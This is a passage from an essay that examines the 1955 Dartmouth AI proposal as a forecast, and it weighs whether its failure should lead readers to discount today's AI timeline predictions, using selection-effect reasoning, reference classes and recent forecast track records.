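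Armstrong and two colleagues then wrote the fullest assessment of the proposal as a forecast, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). They begin by warning about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was inevitable and that those involved should have foreseen it. To counter this bias, they try to judge the proposal only by what its authors could have known in 1955.

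In their view, the proposal rests mainly on expert judgement. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks, get quick feedback and can divide a problem into parts. McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon divided the problem well, and they had plenty of feedback about what computers could do. But nobody had feedback about how long it takes to build an intelligent machine, which is harder to judge.

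Armstrong and colleagues also find an implicit outside view in the proposal. The proposers had a long record of getting useful results from simple models of complex problems, and they assumed they could solve the problems of AI too because these looked similar. The paper acknowledges that this is a guess about their reasoning. If it is right, they used their own successes as the reference class. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, the forum version of the analysis, thought ambitious scientific and industrial projects would have been a better reference class. The commenter added that people often fit the estimates for such projects to the deadline and budget, when they should start from the amount of work and the risks.

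Confidence was reasonable in 1955. Logic and information theory had advanced quickly, and computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people. No one yet knew about Moravec's paradox, the observation, named after Hans Moravec, that computers need relatively little computation for reasoning that people find difficult but an enormous amount for seeing and moving, which people find easy. Someone who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would expect a chess-playing machine with the right body to see and move like a cat without much trouble.

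One commenter on Armstrong's post said the paradox had always seemed obvious, and another asked how to separate that feeling from hindsight bias. Some of the proposal's authors seem to have partly seen the problem. In the proposal, Shannon wanted to start with simple environments and Minsky thought a machine had to learn the effects of its own movements, but neither warned that this might be the hardest part.

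Armstrong and colleagues also give reasons for doubt that were available at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the human mind is. The early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems, in which case progress would soon slow. The computers of 1955 were also vastly simpler than a brain.

Armstrong and colleagues write that the proposal's full text "doesn't give the impression of excessive optimism or overconfidence", but they go on to criticise its authors' overconfidence and say that it needed "more humility and qualifiers". The two judgements are compatible if the second is about the opening paragraph, since many of the later statements are heavily qualified. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that plausible predictions have rarely "turned out to be so wrong". That is too harsh on such a limited forecast, but the case troubled them because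 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider and early critic of AI, did better than the Dartmouth experts, who should have been far more reliable by the paper's criteria.

### The lesson about human concepts

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Dartmouth group believed it could formalise all of its informal concepts because it could formalise parts of them. Words like "abstraction" seem clear to human readers, who can therefore overlook how much a programmer would have to specify. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that human concepts are "a very poor guide" to the nature of the problem of AI and to the time and effort it needs.

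The case supports this only weakly. The participants barely worked together, so the workshop would probably have disappointed McCarthy even if concepts had been easy to formalise. The proposal also did not call for writing down every concept by hand, since one of its aims was to find out how neuron nets could form concepts.

Another commenter on the forum version concluded instead that the Dartmouth group had underestimated how hard it is to learn from data, and suggested avoiding informal discussion of powerful AI altogether. Someone else objected that the group's mistake does not justify this suggestion, because a person who wrongly expected chemists to turn any element into any other could still reason sensibly about what would happen if they did.

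The lesson holds up well as a warning about writing human knowledge into a program by hand. Better evidence for it comes from the expert systems that companies built in the 1980s, which drew conclusions from rules that specialists supplied and programmers coded by hand. Bostrom reports that small systems were of little use, while large ones were expensive to build and keep up to date.

The lesson is less useful for predicting when machines will have an ability, because a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to formalise the concept first. Bostrom describes a neural network that learned to distinguish the sonar signals of submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts. Language models have since learned to use language in a similar way, on a far larger scale. In 2014, a reader might have inferred from the lesson that machines would not use language well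 for many decades, because nobody could say precisely how people do it. That forecast would have been wrong within about ten years. If human concepts are a poor guide to how long AI will take, relying on them can make a forecast too late as easily as too early.

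## What the case can show about AI forecasts today

Muehlhauser studied past forecasts partly because he had met the view that people have overhyped AI before, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. When people support this view with the Dartmouth proposal, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1955 leading experts forecast a significant advance in AI within one summer.
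2. The forecast failed because experts in AI lean towards optimism.
3. People who forecast AI today belong to the same reference class as the proposal's authors.
4. Therefore, readers should discount today's forecasts.

Discounting a forecast here means expecting the milestone later than the forecaster does. Being less sure of the date is different, because it means giving more probability to both earlier and later dates.

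### Expert opinion after the proposal

The proposal's four signatories knew as much as anyone could in 1955 about a machine that did not exist. But four people are a small sample of expert opinion, and within a few years one of them was publicly much more cautious.

In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Shannon described a chart by the mathematician Ed Moore that ranked scientists from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers already came close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the latter end. Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain if somebody first described the brain exactly, but he said that nobody could. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which groups of components shared each function and no single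 part had an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very difficult to invent. Today's neural networks spread their functions in much this way, though they run on ordinary digital hardware.

In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that use rules of thumb. He expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He wrote that a takeover by machines smarter than people, if it ever happened, was "a long way in the future". But he also warned that predictions are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Years later, in Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he called it "certainly plausible" that machines would surpass humans in a few decades.

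None of this shows what Shannon believed when he signed the proposal. He may have become more cautious after watching the field for six years, or he may never have taken the summer forecast very seriously.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel in 1961. He said he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Scientists disagreed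 in a similar way on *The Thinking Machine*, a CBS program of the period. One refused to agree that machines think until they produced something genuinely new, while another confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

Experts disagreed, so it mattered whose forecasts a listener discounted. It would have helped to assume that progress would be slower than Minsky expected, but doing the same with Shannon's expectations would have done little good, since Muehlhauser finds them reasonable even in hindsight.

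Muehlhauser asked himself whether a careful observer could have known better. He thinks he might well have believed the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours and a serious attempt to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. Dreyfus argued that AI research kept repeating a pattern of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty. Muehlhauser expected a poor critique but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

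He admits he cannot be sure, because he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years went. His answer is also about the 1960s, whereas in August 1955 there was no Dreyfus report and hardly any field to spend 40 hours studying. The closest to a careful observer then was Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, who discounted the summer forecast in making his "modest gamble", without any theory about AI experts' optimism.

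### Whether optimism caused the failure

The participants' separate agendas explain much of why the group made no joint advance. But suppose optimism was a plausible cause too. A calculation with invented numbers can give an idea of how much one failure should change a reader's mind about AI experts in general.

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that AI experts are biased towards optimism, and that a forecast like the Dartmouth proposal's fails 60% of the time if they are biased and 20% of the time if they are not. In 100 such cases, experts would be biased in 50, and the forecast would fail in 30 of those. It would also fail in 10 of the 50 cases without bias. Bias is therefore present in 30 of the 40 failures, so one failed forecast raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%.

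That is a big change for a single case, and it assumes that whoever chose the case ignored the outcome. A writer who goes looking for a failed forecast will find one whether or not experts are biased. The reader would then see a failure in all 100 imaginary cases, with bias present in 50, so confidence should stay at 50%. Counting the successes too would correct this selection effect. If the reader checked ten independent forecasts and found six failures, the probability of bias, using the same numbers, would be about 98%. With two failures, it would be about 3%.

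How much the Dartmouth proposal can show about AI forecasts today depends on where a reader finds it. Historians of AI would have included it whatever happened that summer, because it gave the field its name, so a reader who finds it in a history can reasonably update a little on its disappointing outcome. A list of embarrassing predictions includes it only because it disappointed, and its appearance there should hardly change a reader's view of today's forecasts.

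The update is even smaller if the forecast would probably have failed anyway. Suppose that, with late funding and busy participants, it would have failed 75% of the time under unbiased organisers and 90% of the time under biased ones. Then a reader who was 50% confident that the organisers were biased should be only about 55% confident after learning of the failure.

Comparing many experts with other people is a better test of experts' optimism. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a good theoretical reason to expect some optimism, which is that people who think AI will progress quickly are more likely to go into AI. The effect should be stronger among people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. In a collection of published predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median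 AI researcher outside AGI. But the statements made since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers might have known more.

An earlier analysis of the same collection, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012), found no difference between experts and non-experts. The 2014 case study repeated this result, which came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The analysis had apparently used a column recording how each person had reached a prediction, in which one option was "expert authority". As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, confirmed the mistake and attributed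 it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, and Grace published the result. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, other AI researchers in 27%, futurists in 47% and everybody else in 13%. People who work directly on human-level AI seem to expect it sooner. The figures cannot show whether these researchers expect it too soon, because nobody yet knows the right date.

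### The choice of reference class

Even if the Dartmouth proposal reflected its writers' bias, that matters now only if today's forecasters resemble them in the relevant way. The proposal belongs to several reference classes, and the lesson depends on which one is used.

The Dartmouth proposal was a funding application. Applicants have an incentive to promise as much as the funder will believe, so it makes sense to discount what people say about AI while they are asking for money, whether from a foundation in 1955 or from investors in 2026. This incentive isn't specific to AI, and it gives no reason to distrust a forecaster who isn't seeking funding.

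The proposal was also a plan for an ambitious research project that its authors would carry out themselves. People tend to expect their own projects to take less time than similar projects have taken, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and colleagues cite research suggesting that managers often estimate a project's length well when they are not directly involved in it. The lesson from such projects is to lengthen the insiders' schedule. If comparable projects took twice as long as planned, a laboratory's two-year plan becomes a four-year plan. The size of this adjustment has to come from a record of many projects, not from one summer at Dartmouth, and the adjustment does not apply to outsiders' estimates.

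Stretching a schedule works best for what Armstrong and colleagues call "grind", meaning work that can be done with enough effort and resources, and works badly for problems that need a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. If building human-level AI is similarly difficult, forecasts of it need much larger error bars. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that month, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct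 the next day. The example still supports large error bars, since few people expected the proof. But it came early, so a habit of pushing every AI date back would have made forecasts of it worse.

Most people who cite the proposal are probably thinking of a different class, dated predictions of human-level AI. The proposal fits this class badly because it gave no such date. The 2014 case study drew on 95 of these predictions, made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of about 26 years. Over a third of all the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

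The British mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts shifted in a similar way. In 1962 he guessed that machines would start an explosive development in science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 his date for a machine that far surpassed human intellect was about 1994, give or take ten years, or 24 years away. When so many forecasters give a similar wait whatever the year, that wait is weak evidence of when AI will come. It is sensible to widen the range of dates in both directions, but moving the whole range later would need some further reason.

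The failures in this class do not supply that reason, even though all of them were too early. Until human-level AI exists, a dated prediction can be shown wrong only if it was too early. Good's predicted date of 1978 has passed, but a prediction of 2080 could be thirty years too late and nobody could tell yet.

The way people publish and collect predictions also skews the record toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others will not, so someone collecting predictions finds only the early dates. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do.

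### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasts of what AI would do by a given year are a fairer test, because they can turn out too slow as well as too fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow.

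Mathematics produced the largest misses. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

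Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that whatever they promised in six months was likely to take between six and 18. One would expect about that much optimism from people running their own projects and raising money for them. The argument from the proposal therefore has some force against company leaders, but AI experts in general expected progress to be slower than it was.

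The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so if enthusiasm for AI makes people overestimate progress, their forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
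| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's forecasts were too high for fixing software and public concern, and about right or too low elsewhere. The largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

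These results deserve some of the same suspicion as the Dartmouth case. The forecasts all cover one short period, so a single acceleration could make nearly all of them underestimate progress. That makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the fast and slow trends. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts would have looked like hype.

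Sceptics' predictions can also be checked against what happened. Luu does this for a widely cited critic of AI in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Luu has also checked enthusiasts' predictions, and in a 2022 review found those of well-known futurists generally wrong.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) describes how a general distrust of AI forecasts can lead to error. In 2015 Matthews wrote an article dismissing worries about advanced AI as speculation about a technology that did not exist, partly because few mainstream institutions took the subject seriously. Matthews now considers this a plain mistake and has much more trust in the people who were worried. That added trust calls for caution, because picking out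 a group for having been right involves the same selection effect as picking out a proposal for having failed. Matthews also no longer rejects predictions of 30% annual economic growth outright, while remaining extremely sceptical of them, and this more modest change is easier to defend.

A defender of the argument from the proposal can reply that all this concerns the wrong kind of forecast. Predicting next year's benchmark score suits expert judgement because the forecaster has a precise measure, a trend to extend and a result within months. Someone predicting the date of human-level AI has none of these, and neither did McCarthy and his co-authors.

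The reply is a good one, and Epoch AI's survey supports it. Respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. People who agree about future scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while the researcher Ege Erdil argued that it was several decades away. A crucial difference between them was how much they thought benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

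Many forecasters still expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' range is wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

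The same panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The panel could underestimate progress in software and still be right about the professions as a whole. But its members include leading AI experts, so anyone who discounts expert forecasts because of the Dartmouth proposal would have to move the panel's date even later than 2050, although its most recent error was to expect progress to be too slow.
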